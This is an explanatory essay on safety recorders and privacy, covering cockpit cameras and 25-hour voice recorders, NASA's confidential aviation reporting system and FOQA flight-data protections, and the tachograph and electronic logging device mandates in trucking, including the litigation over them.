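The NTSB has recommended cockpit cameras since 2000, but the FAA has not required them on airliners. Even without a mandate, Congress extended the limits on disclosure and use in court to video in 2000, and in 2018 it added rules for still images, which the NTSB must edit to hide people's identities before publishing them. Pilots continued to object to cameras, so the lack of a privacy law cannot be their only reason.

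Investigators want cameras because some events in a cockpit leave no trace on the other recorders. A leading example at the NTSB's hearing in July 2004 was the USAir crash near Pittsburgh. Some people argued that a camera would have shown whether the pilot was pushing the rudder pedal or the pedal was moving the pilot's foot. The NTSB also cited the 1997 crash of a SilkAir 737, in which someone had deliberately disabled the existing recorders.

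Captain John Cox, who had taken part in the USAir investigation for ALPA, thought that video could have misled investigators. A picture of a foot on a pedal does not show whether the foot is pushing the pedal or the pedal is pushing the foot, so they might have blamed the pilot and left a dangerous fault in the rudder system uncorrected. Cox preferred measurements, and noted that newer large airliners already recorded close to 1,000 parameters. In the SilkAir case, a piece of tape could have covered a camera, and the crash would have happened anyway.

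The point about the rudder pedal is good, but the claim that the crash would have happened anyway is much weaker, since no recorder prevents the accident it records. Cox also testified that ALPA's staff could not find one unsolved accident involving a US airline in the previous twenty years. That is more persuasive, although it leaves out foreign accidents such as SilkAir's and doesn't account for how long investigations take. The NTSB took more than four years over the USAir crash.

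Pilots' unions abroad made similar arguments at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. In *High level opposition grows against the use of AIRS*, Reynolds gave the view of the New Zealand pilots' union, where he was senior technical officer. He cited research by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority that found cockpit images had little value and risked misleading investigators, and he thought somebody would inevitably leak the footage.

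The unions, with support from several governments and from airline and manufacturing associations, persuaded ICAO to remove the word "images" from the title of its proposed standard. The revised version called for recording what the cockpit displays showed and which switches the crew used, without filming people. This would give investigators much of what they wanted from a camera, but would not show a collapsed pilot or a smoke-filled cockpit.

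### From two hours to 25

Pilots have had less success in resisting longer audio recordings. The FAA had already raised the minimum from 30 minutes to two hours, but the NTSB found that this was still too short for many nonfatal events. A severe crash cuts power to the recorder, which preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft may fly on to its next destination before anyone reports the event, and the recorder overwrites the audio unless someone cuts the power in time.

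An incident at San Francisco in July 2017 led the NTSB to ask for longer cockpit voice recordings. An Air Canada Airbus A320 cleared to land on a runway lined up instead with the parallel taxiway, where other aircraft were waiting. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two of them before it began to climb. By the time Air Canada's managers learned how serious the event was, the recorder had recorded over the crew's conversation. Investigators therefore had no direct evidence of what the pilots thought they were seeing, how they coordinated or how tired they were.

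In October 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders for all new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. Its report listed 14 events since 2003 in which the recorder had overwritten the audio. By 2024 the NTSB had identified 14 more such investigations since 2018. These included seven serious runway incursions in 2023, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was on a runway in error, and the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, in January 2024. According to *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026), the missing audio hindered the investigation into the Alaska crew's difficulties in communicating.

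ICAO adopted a 25-hour standard for cockpit voice recorders in 2016, covering commercial aircraft over 27,000 kilograms (59,525 pounds) built after January 1, 2021, and the European Union had a similar rule. In the United States, the FAA did not propose its own version until December 2023, and only for new aircraft.

The FAA received 114 submissions, and 37 commenters raised the issue of privacy. ALPA and four other unions feared the release or misuse of the extra recordings. The Teamsters, which also represents pilots, warned that crews would censor themselves if they thought employers might misread their conversations. This could weaken crew resource management, the practice of sharing information openly and challenging one another's decisions. The Independent Pilots Association complained that some countries used recordings in criminal cases despite ICAO's rules. Three individual commenters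 pointed out that 25 hours of sound would include earlier flights unrelated to the incident.

In its reply, the FAA stressed that the existing limits apply to a recording of any length. It said it knew of no report that it had misused a recording or passed one to an unauthorised person. By the time it issued the final rule, Congress had ordered 25-hour recorders on new airliners, so the FAA had to require them on those aircraft. For other aircraft, it decided that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concern.

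The FAA's answer is convincing about its own use of recordings. But many of the objections were about airlines, foreign prosecutors and leaks, and on these the agency told pilots to take their concerns to the operators that own the recorders. It also did not address the loss of the short loop, the safeguard that Warren had offered pilots in 1954. With 25 hours of audio, pilots have to rely much more on the law for protection.

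Congress considered technical safeguards as well as legal ones. A draft amendment published by the House Transportation Committee would have allowed recordings deleted by crews to be kept in a form that only the NTSB and the manufacturer could retrieve. According to the House Democrats' summary, the Act is stricter about deletion: the data protection rule due by 2027 must guard against anyone deliberately erasing a recording after an event that operators must report to the NTSB, and offenders may face civil and criminal penalties.

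Cost was a minor issue for new aircraft. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and the FAA put the total at $6.6 million a year. Refitting existing aircraft would be much more expensive because owners would have to buy a whole new recorder. At about $25,000 each for 23,273 aircraft, the FAA estimated the equipment bill at $582 million, compared with $151 million for new aircraft built over 20 years. Both figures are undiscounted. The NTSB, which counted 13,500 aircraft, thought the FAA had greatly overestimated the number. L3Harris, which makes recorders and would gain from a refit, counted 8,243.

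The FAA left refitting out of its rule, partly because of this expense. But Congress had already required it for airliners in the 2024 Act, and the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators dated August 2026, confirms that this duty takes effect without any further rule. The FAA did give makers of smaller aircraft more time, after they objected that the international standard did not cover them and that they would need to change their certification plans. The deadlines, which apply to aircraft that must already carry a voice recorder, are now as follows:

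| Aircraft | When it must have a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| Airliners, and airline-type aircraft with 30 or more seats, built on or after May 16, 2025 | From new |
| The same types, built earlier | By May 16, 2030 |
| Other aircraft of 59,525 pounds or more with up to 29 seats, built on or after February 2, 2027 | From new |
| Lighter aircraft outside scheduled airline service, built on or after February 2, 2029 | From new |

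Many airliners can keep flying with two-hour recorders until 2030. Godlewski reports that in July 2026 the FAA advised operators to cut power to the recorder after any reportable event and to add this step to their flight, maintenance and dispatch manuals. The advice is not binding, so audio from a near miss may still be lost if nobody remembers to pull the circuit breaker.

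## Confidential safety reports and protection for those who report

Often only the people involved in a near miss know how close they came to an accident. A recorder may show that an aircraft flew too low, but not that the pilot misread a chart or misunderstood a controller. People had good reason to hide such mistakes, because they could lose their licence for admitting one. From 1976 the United States obtained their accounts in exchange for the regulator giving up some of its power to punish. Airlines and pilots' unions later won similar terms for flight data.

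### Why NASA receives the reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots and told the FAA, but according to NASA, there was no accepted way to pass the warning on to the rest of the industry.

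The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised confidentiality and said it would waive penalties, but AOPA, the association of private aircraft owners and pilots, says the programme received no reports in its first six months. However, Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that reporting rose about tenfold once NASA took over, which implies that a few reports had come in before then.

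Pilots distrusted the FAA for reasons besides its power to punish them. From 1968 to 1971 the agency had run a scheme for reporting near collisions that offered immunity. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the scheme. Many people who had supplied information for the FAA's research on near collisions also believed that the agency had manipulated or omitted data.

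ALPA told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself, and pressed for NASA to receive them instead. The FAA accepted that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, as its *NASA Reporting* acknowledges. NASA did aviation research but had no power to regulate or punish anyone. It had its own interest in the reports, because its researchers wanted them for their work on human error (*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*), but this gave it a reason to keep the trust of the people who sent them.

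The FAA and NASA signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding. Organisations of pilots, controllers and business operators agreed to recommend it to their members after the FAA made small changes, such as keeping airline names out of the database. The system received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The contrast with 1975 is good evidence for using a trusted third party, though the organisations' support probably helped too.

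### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report online or by post. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff stamp the report with the date and time, and two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days.

The analysts first check whether a report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with copies to the FAA. It leaves the reporter's name on these reports.

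The analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail, which they could not do if the reports were anonymous from the start. In 1979 about 16 per cent of reports needed a call, and the analysts reached roughly 70 per cent of those reporters.

NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts remove names and other identifying details, add the coded report to a public database and destroy the original. Reports not selected for full analysis stay out of that database, but NASA keeps a broad classification of each one. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

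If a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to whoever could fix it, such as the FAA or an airport, but it cannot order a repair. In the first three months NASA sent 130 alerts and received responses to 108. By April 2026 it had sent more than 8,150.

In one early case, controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before they told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. Eisenbraun notes that this was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there. Other alerts from that period led an airport to resurface a slippery runway and map publishers to correct charts.

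Recent alerts often concern smaller matters. In 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on closed pavement so that crews would not mistake it for a taxiway. Some alerts turn out not to involve a lasting hazard. After one about ramp procedures at Charlotte, the FAA replied that a controller had given the crew the wrong instructions.

### The penalty waiver

Reporters have two protections. A regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anybody, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. This does not help a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers in another way, for example from a controller. For that situation the agency offers a waiver. It may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person meets four conditions:

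- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation, in an enforcement case, during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

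People can use the returned strip to prove that they filed a report, so the FAA does not need to ask NASA who has reported. A separate scheme covers air traffic controllers.

The original waiver was much more generous. One report protected everyone involved in an incident. In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver and keep only the confidentiality, saying that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." He said the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

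Pilots, controllers and John Burton, the congressman who chaired the oversight subcommittee, opposed him. Burton replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed, which was an administrative fault. ASRS managers examined about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver did not apply in 21 of those because of deliberate conduct or other exclusions.

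Bond settled for a compromise. Since 1979 the waiver has protected only people who file a report and can prove they did, and the FAA can finish its investigation. Reports rose from about 5,500 a year at the time of the dispute to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), although opponents had warned that they would dry up if people lost the incentive to file. The narrower waiver was evidently enough, but abolishing it, as Bond originally planned, might have had a different result.

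Pilots still call the form a "get out of jail free card" (General Aviation News, 2025). Some critics think the waiver excuses carelessness, and it does excuse some. But a recorded violation rules out another waiver for five years, and judges have read the conditions strictly. In a case on Justia, a pilot named Booher had filed a report but lost on appeal because the violation was deliberate. The NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, has gone further and upheld a ruling that conduct may not count as inadvertent even if it was not deliberate. The law firm Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction* criticises that decision as harmful to the programme.

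### Flight data from ordinary flights

Airlines can also look for safety problems in recorded data from routine flights, a practice known in the United States as Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). British Airways began such a programme in 1962. By 1997 about 33 foreign airlines had one but only four American airlines did, according to *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress. GAO found that the main obstacle in the United States was concern about who else might get the data.

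The quick access recorder saves the measurements on a removable disk or card, which staff collect every 3 to 20 days. Software then checks each flight for 40 to 80 defined events, such as descending too fast at a given height, and flags any that exceed the airline's limit. A team made up mostly of union pilots decides whether each warning is valid. In one case, the software flagged heavy use of the rudder on landing, but the team dismissed the warning because the pilot had been correcting for a crosswind.

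One airline found that its aircraft descended too steeply much more often at a particular runway than elsewhere, and concluded that air traffic control was bringing them in too high. When the airline showed the FAA its findings, the approach was changed. Pilots had already complained of high, fast approaches at various airports, but the data gave managers evidence of how common they were.

Airlines and unions feared that the FAA would use the data to punish them, that journalists would get it under the Freedom of Information Act, and that lawyers would demand it in lawsuits. Pilots also feared that their employers would use it to discipline them, so the unions negotiated agreements in which airlines generally promised not to. The software moves the flight number and day of the month into a separate file with restricted access. Only a "gatekeeper", normally a union representative, can work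 out who was flying. The gatekeeper may call the crew to ask what happened, so the airline can learn the reason for a mistake without learning who made it. Airlines usually deleted identifying details within seven days.

The threat of FAA penalties took longer to resolve. In 1995 the agency promised in a letter not to use the data for enforcement, but airlines and unions wanted a regulation. The FAA's lawyers thought the agency could not legally promise to ignore evidence that an aircraft was unsafe or a pilot unqualified. The unions pointed out that the rule on cockpit voice recordings had no such exception. In April 2000 Congress directed the FAA to propose protection for airlines and their employees except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts.

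The FAA's proposal that July still allowed it to use the data for "remedial" rather than punitive enforcement. Airline and pilot groups objected in a joint comment that this would destroy the programme. The agency gave way in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), which added section 13.401 to its regulations. The section bars the use of FOQA data in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

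To qualify, an airline needs an FAA-approved plan for collecting the data and fixing the problems it finds. It must report each correction to the agency and submit combined statistics from many flights. The FAA can withdraw approval if the airline ignores a hazard. It can also send inspectors wherever the statistics look worrying and take enforcement action based on what the inspectors observe.

Twelve airlines and other operators already had programmes when the FAA issued the rule, three times as many as in 1997, so the letter had been enough for some operators. But industry groups had warned that the programmes would not continue without a regulation.

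Safety records could still be disclosed in lawsuits. After a 1994 crash at Charlotte, a federal court refused to exempt an airline's voluntary safety records from disclosure but limited how the other side could use them. In a case over the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, another court protected reports that American Airlines employees had made under a joint programme with the FAA, unless the plaintiffs could show a strong need for them. Neither ruling guaranteed the same treatment for flight data, whereas a federal statute already restricted the use of cockpit recordings in court.

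### Withholding safety data from the public

Before 2001, airlines let FAA staff study the trends on site but would not let them take anything away, because the Freedom of Information Act might then apply to it. Congress had tried to remove this fear in 1996 by allowing the agency to withhold voluntarily supplied safety information. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) put the law into effect as 14 CFR Part 193.

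The FAA protects information only after issuing an order that covers that type of information. To do so, the agency must find that the information is voluntarily provided, relates to safety or security, helps the agency do its job and would be harder to obtain if the public could see it. It must also find that secrecy is consistent with its safety and security duties. Once the order is in place, the FAA refuses Freedom of Information Act requests for the information, and releases it under subpoena only if both the agency and the supplier agree or a court orders it to. The rule does not cover data that the law requires a company to submit. The FAA can publish summaries without names to explain a new regulation, and can disclose protected information in criminal cases.

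News organisations, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, commented on the proposal. Critics argued that people need safety information to judge the FAA's work, and that the rule would let companies hide problems. The FAA agreed that the public had a strong interest in disclosure. But it said that it would not receive the data unless they were protected, and that secrecy would give it a chance to correct hazards it would otherwise never hear about.

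When some commenters asked why the FAA did not make reporting compulsory, the agency answered that companies under a legal duty tend to supply only what the rule requires. This is more convincing for pilots' accounts than for flight data, because the government can order an airline to copy a disk but can't make someone be candid about a mistake. Still, the manager of the FAA's trial programme told GAO that a mandate would stifle innovation and lead airlines to do the minimum.

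Since 2012, the U.S. Code has directly barred the FAA from publishing FOQA data unless details identifying the people or companies that supplied it have been removed. In 2024 Congress extended the ban to information that companies submit in connection with a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks, even if regulations require them to have one. The argument that nobody would supply the information without secrecy is weaker when the system is mandatory.

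The criticism applies less to the NASA system, whose database anyone can search. However, the public can't use it to compare airlines, because it omits their names.

### What the reports can show about safety

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Its total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. These numbers show that people are willing to report, but they don't measure whether flying is becoming more dangerous. Intake fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Airlines can also forward copies of reports from their own internal systems, so the total can rise without an increase in hazards.

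Reporting is voluntary, and some groups report far more than others. Controllers filed 44.5 per cent of the reports in an early analysis but only 3 per cent in February 2026. It seems unlikely that controllers now see so few problems. They have their own reporting programme, and only pilots have the waiver as a reason to file with NASA. Eisenbraun also found that most reports from outside the airlines and the military came from professionally flown aircraft, so the system held less information about the weather problems of amateur pilots.

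This matters less for finding hazards than for measuring them. Two reports were enough to expose the problem at Las Vegas, without a count of how many other pilots had received the same instruction. FOQA is better for measurement because it covers every recorded flight on the aircraft an airline has equipped, including flights on which the crew noticed nothing. But airlines define events differently, which makes it harder to compare them, and the data show what an aircraft did but not why. Several airlines therefore planned to use reports and FOQA data together.

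There is little firm evidence of how many accidents either programme has prevented. In 1979 an advisory subcommittee said ASRS had proven safety benefits but conceded that it had not yet caused significant organisational change. The FAA's regional directors told Bond that the system had given them no significant new data. The directors were hardly neutral, since Bond wanted to restrict the waiver, but most of the system's admirers also had an interest in keeping it.

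NASA now credits the system with contributing to the 1981 ban on non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and to the development of collision warning equipment. Both claims are plausible, but other people and organisations also contributed. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

The early estimates for FOQA had a similar weakness. An FAA contractor calculated that a programme covering 50 aircraft would avoid $165,000 a year in accident costs, but the calculation assumed that the programme would cut those costs by 1 per cent. The contractor also expected savings of about $1.5 million on fuel and engine maintenance, roughly twice the programme's annual cost of $759,000. GAO could not verify these figures, but if they were close, an airline could justify the programme without counting any safety benefit.

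## Driving-time recorders in trucks and the privacy of drivers

Regulators won pilots' cooperation partly by promising not to use certain records to punish them. They could not make truck drivers the same promise, because the purpose of recording drivers' hours is to catch people who drive for too long. The privacy dispute was therefore over how much a device should record, who could read the record and how far employers could exploit it. British unions helped delay driving-time recorders for most of the 1970s. American drivers persuaded a court to strike down one mandate in 2011 but lost their case against a much broader one in 2016.

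### Britain and the "spy in the cab"

A tachograph records a vehicle's speed and distance, and when its driver drives or rests. For decades the usual model traced these readings onto a paper disc that turned once a day. In 1970 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted Regulation 1463/70, which required member states to make operators fit and use tachographs. It covered most goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, and buses and coaches that did not run regular services, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament.

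The United Kingdom accepted the regulation when it joined the Community in 1973, but let operators decide whether to use the device. Trade unions called it "the spy in the cab" and opposed making it compulsory. The European Commission eventually took the British government to court.

Britain argued in its defence that voluntary use served the regulation's aims well enough, and that compulsion would provoke strikes that would damage the whole economy. The fear was reasonable, as a lorry drivers' strike disrupted the country in January 1979, while the case was pending. That month an opposition MP, Peter Temple-Morris, accused the transport secretary, William Rodgers, of delaying for years and missing the chance to settle the tachograph question as part of the haulage dispute.

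On February 7, 1979, the European Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* that practical difficulties did not entitle a member state to opt out of a rule it had accepted. The judgment concerned Britain's obligations to the Community and did not address the drivers' complaint about surveillance.

Rodgers told the Commons in March that there were "no formal sanctions" if Britain ignored the court's ruling, although the Commission could bring the government back to court. Jackson Moore, an official of the United Road Transport Union, threatened an all-out strike if the government ordered operators to fit tachographs. But the trade magazine Commercial Motor noted that employers were readier to accept them than a few years earlier, and that the unions had recently kept a low profile on the issue. The government told the Lords that it had "reluctantly concluded" that it must accept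 the ruling, and tachographs became compulsory by the end of 1981. Britain gave way because it had already committed itself to the regulation, and there is little sign that anyone had persuaded the drivers.

### Paper logs and the first American attempts

American regulators have limited truckers' hours under a 1935 statute meant to reduce accidents caused by fatigue. Drivers had to keep a paper log of when they were driving, doing other work, resting in the sleeper berth or off duty. They kept copies for seven days, then gave them to their motor carrier, the company responsible for the truck, which had to keep them for six months. Inspectors could read the logs at the roadside and order a driver who had broken the rules to stop work.

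Paper logs were easy to falsify, since a driver who exceeded the limit, now 11 hours of driving, could leave out the extra time. In 1995 Congress told regulators to consider "automated and tamperproof recording devices" as part of a wider effort against fatigue. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) took over trucking safety in 2000, proposed requiring such devices that year, and dropped the idea in 2003.

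The FMCSA gave two main reasons. It could not estimate the costs or benefits, because few carriers used the devices and it had not tested any, and it wanted more time to consider privacy and other uses of the data. A federal appeals court in Washington, which struck down the wider 2003 rule on other grounds, sharply criticized the first reason. The agency had allowed carriers to use the devices for over 15 years, and the judges could not "fathom" why it had not tested them on the road.

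The FMCSA next aimed at the worst offenders. In 2007 it proposed to require recorders only for carriers that had violated the hours rules at a rate above 10 per cent in two reviews within two years. Many commenters thought this would catch too few companies. The final rule of April 2010 required only one such review, and the agency justified the change by noting that carriers failing that test had a crash rate 40 per cent higher than the industry's. Offending carriers would have to put recorders in their entire fleets for two years, after which they could go back to paper. The rule gave the industry until June 2012 to prepare.

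### The court strikes down the 2010 rule

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents drivers who own their trucks, challenged the rule with three individual drivers. The FMCSA replied that they had sued too early, since none of them had been ordered to install a recorder. The judges rejected this argument because the agency had defended the rule as a way to change behaviour immediately. They also pointed out that if 11 of a carrier's 100 drivers broke the rules, the 89 innocent drivers would have to use recorders too.

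The drivers argued that the rule ignored the risk of recorders being used to harass them, that the FMCSA had not shown the rule's benefits, and that the rule violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. The Seventh Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2011) struck down the rule because of the harassment issue and did not decide the other two.

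Congress had required any rule mandating monitoring devices to "ensure that the devices are not used to harass vehicle operators", although carriers could use them to monitor productivity. The FMCSA therefore had to explain how harassment differed from legitimate supervision. It addressed the subject directly in only one sentence, where it stated that it had taken the requirement into account.

OOIDA had given the agency examples of the pressure carriers put on drivers. Others, including the Teamsters union, had described carriers using live data from the devices to push drivers to do more, even when they were tired. The judges thought the FMCSA should have found out what kinds of harassment already occurred, how often, and whether instant transmission to the employer would make it worse. It could have compared carriers that used recorders with carriers that did not. The agency's lawyers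 argued that its study of privacy also covered harassment. But an employer can harass a driver with information it is entitled to hold, and the court treated privacy and harassment as separate problems.

The victory was narrow, because the court did not rule that recorders were unlawful or too intrusive. The FMCSA chose not to appeal and promised to address harassment in a later rule, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Will Rewrite EOBR Rule to Address Court's Concerns* (2011). The agency had already proposed recorders for far more carriers before the judgment, so the lawsuit did not cause the broader mandate that followed. However, the lawsuit did lead to some written protections for drivers alongside that mandate.

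### Why large carriers wanted a mandate

Many of the largest carriers had installed electronic logs years before the law required them, so they were following hours limits that a competitor with a paper logbook could evade. Large carriers, many of them members of the American Trucking Associations, supported a mandate because it would make competition fairer, according to FreightWaves' *Appellate court upholds federal ELD mandate*. They had also already paid for their devices, so most of the new expense would fall on others.

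Owner-drivers could earn more by falsifying paper logs. Truckers are often paid by the mile and may wait for hours, unpaid, while a warehouse loads or unloads the truck. A driver who recorded some of that time as rest could still cover the distance. In 2015 the FMCSA estimated that better compliance with the hours rules would cost the industry about $790 million a year, on top of about $1 billion a year for the devices. The device rule did not shorten the permitted hours, so the $790 million is roughly the cost of obeying existing limits.

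Many drivers resented the surveillance itself, even if they also lost money because of it, so it would be unfair to dismiss their privacy argument as a cover for cheating. Karen Levy, a sociologist who wrote a book about the devices, told Truckers News that drivers took the recorders as a sign that the government did not trust them to tell the truth. Many thought that the real problems were low pay and long waits at loading docks, which a recorder would not fix.

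### The mandate of 2012 and 2015

In 2012 Congress ordered regulators to require an electronic logging device (ELD) in most commercial vehicles. The device had to record drivers' hours "accurately and automatically". Congress also told regulators to consider drivers' privacy, protect the confidentiality of personal data and prevent harassment, and it required measures to ensure that officials used the data only to enforce the hours rules. This restriction is much weaker than those on cockpit recordings, because it still allows officials to use the data for enforcement, which is what drivers feared.

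The FMCSA held two public sessions on harassment and surveyed drivers and carriers before it issued *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). Starting December 18, 2017, the rule applied to most drivers who had to keep daily logs, an estimated 3.5 million people. Carriers that already used an older type of recorder had two more years to replace it.

The agency exempted vehicles made before model year 2000, drivers who needed a log on no more than 8 days in any 30, and drivers delivering the vehicle they were driving. These drivers still had to keep paper logs. Some short-haul drivers used timecards and did not have to keep daily logs, so the mandate did not affect them. The FMCSA had considered including them and estimated that this would prevent another 373 crashes a year, but the extra costs exceeded the extra benefits.

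The device is connected to the engine. It makes an entry when the engine starts or stops, when the driver's duty status changes and once an hour while the truck is moving. The amount it records depends on whether the driver is working:

| Situation | What the device records | Precision of location |
|---|---|---|
| On duty | Date, time, location, engine hours, vehicle miles, and the identity of the driver, vehicle and carrier | About one mile |
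| Hourly entry during authorised personal use | The same, but with engine hours and miles left blank | About ten miles |

The coarser location is a simple form of de-identification. The technical specification, *Functional Requirements*, requires the device to measure its position to within half a mile and record its latitude and longitude in degrees to two decimal places. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 0.7 miles. J. J. Keller's *ELD data automatically recorded* shows that the device drops one decimal place during personal use, and a tenth of a degree is about seven miles. An inspector could tell roughly which town a driver visited in the evening, but usually not which house or clinic. This is a clever safeguard because the precise position never enters the log, so nobody has to be trusted to delete it later.

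Carriers must keep the logs for six months. Federal and state safety officials can read them without a warrant, at the roadside or when they audit a carrier. The FMCSA does not keep a central database of the logs. At an inspection, the driver sends the file by web service and email, or by Bluetooth and USB, and the device must also have a display or printer in case the connection fails.

None of these limits restricts what else the carrier collects. Many companies buy the logging function as part of a fleet management system that can also track vehicles and carry messages. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the ELD mandate to a law requiring everyone to carry a phone that can make calls. Since almost every phone now has a camera and GPS, such a law would in effect require people to carry those too. The article argues that the mandate likewise became the backbone of corporate surveillance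 in trucking. Large carriers were monitoring their drivers long before 2017, so the mandate did not cause all of this surveillance, but it put a connected device in the trucks of companies that might never have bought one.

### The 2016 judgment

OOIDA and two drivers, Mark Elrod and Richard Pingel, returned to the Seventh Circuit with five objections to the new rule. This time the court rejected all five, in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016).

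The challengers first complained that the device was not automatic enough. It detects when a truck is moving, but a driver who spends two hours loading has to enter that work by hand and can falsely log it as rest. The judges replied that a device able to distinguish work from rest without the driver's input would need something like constant video or sensors on the driver's body, which would be "breathtakingly invasive". Congress could hardly have meant to require that when it also asked for privacy protection.

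This was an odd argument from people who also objected to surveillance, but the loophole they described was real. The FMCSA acknowledged it by requiring carriers to keep up to eight supporting documents, such as dispatch records and expense receipts, for each day a driver worked. Officials can compare these with the periods the driver entered by hand.

The FMCSA defined harassment as a carrier using information from the device in a way that it knew, or should have known, would lead a driver to break the hours limits or to drive while ill, tired or otherwise impaired. A carrier that does this faces a fine in addition to the penalty for the underlying violation. OOIDA considered the definition too narrow because Congress had banned harassment without qualification.

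The court accepted the agency's explanation that tying harassment to specific violations gave its officials around the country an objective test. It also relied on practical safeguards. Devices that can send messages must have a mute function, so that a dispatcher cannot wake a driver in the sleeper berth. A carrier cannot overwrite the original record, which makes it harder to press a driver into changing a log. The agency had also adopted two of OOIDA's suggestions, an explicit ban on harassment and a procedure for complaints.

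The drivers' only example of harassment that the definition would miss was a carrier pressing someone to drive in dangerous weather. The judges answered that the definition covered this because it included impairment from any cause. That seems generous, since a storm makes the road dangerous without necessarily impairing the driver. A clearer example is a dispatcher who telephones a rested driver about every short stop. The calls may be unpleasant, but the definition does not cover them because they do not cause a violation.

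On this issue the court deferred to the agency's reading of the ambiguous word "harassment." The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so judges hearing the case for the first time now would have to decide for themselves what Congress meant. They might well reach the same result, but the agency could not count on it.

The drivers said the FMCSA's studies did not show that the devices would improve compliance. The court held that the agency did not have to show this. The 2012 law required the government to mandate the devices whatever their costs and benefits, unlike the general statute on truck safety standards, which calls for a comparison of the two. The judges added that the studies were adequate anyway.

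The agency's estimates did not depend mainly on safety:

| Annual estimate for the 2015 rule | $ million (2013 prices) |
|---|---|
| Savings on paperwork | 2,438 |
| Value of crashes avoided | 572 |
| Total benefits | 3,010 |
| Total costs | 1,836 |

These figures use a 7 per cent discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. The court noted that the paperwork savings alone exceeded the costs, and that the drivers had not disputed either number. The mandate might therefore be worthwhile even if it prevented no crashes. However, by the agency's own estimates, its costs were more than three times its safety benefits.

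Congress had also required safeguards for personal data, and OOIDA argued that the agency had provided almost none. But the court noted that the government would not hold the logs itself, that it would remove personal details before putting documents on a public docket, and that existing privacy laws applied to anything it did obtain. Carriers had to protect drivers' records "in a manner consistent with sound business practices".

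These measures protect drivers much more from the government than from their employers. Keeping the logs out of federal hands also keeps most of them beyond the reach of public records requests. But "sound business practices" is a loose standard that leaves much to the carrier's discretion. The court asked only whether the agency had given the matter reasonable thought, which was an easy test to pass after the agency's single sentence on it in 2010.

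### Why inspectors do not need a warrant

OOIDA argued that the mandate was unconstitutional because it amounted to an unreasonable search or seizure. Police generally need a warrant to search businesses as well as homes. The Supreme Court makes an exception for "pervasively regulated" industries, on the theory that people who enter them know the government will inspect their work. It had applied the exception to only four industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. In 2015 the Court had refused to extend it to hotels.

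The judges found that trucking belonged with the four industries the Supreme Court had recognized as closely regulated. Federal law had regulated trucking since 1935 and had limited driving hours under the same statute. The regulations covered everything from drivers' qualifications to brake repairs. Unlike running a hotel, trucking was also dangerous to other people. At least six other federal appeals courts had already reached the same conclusion.

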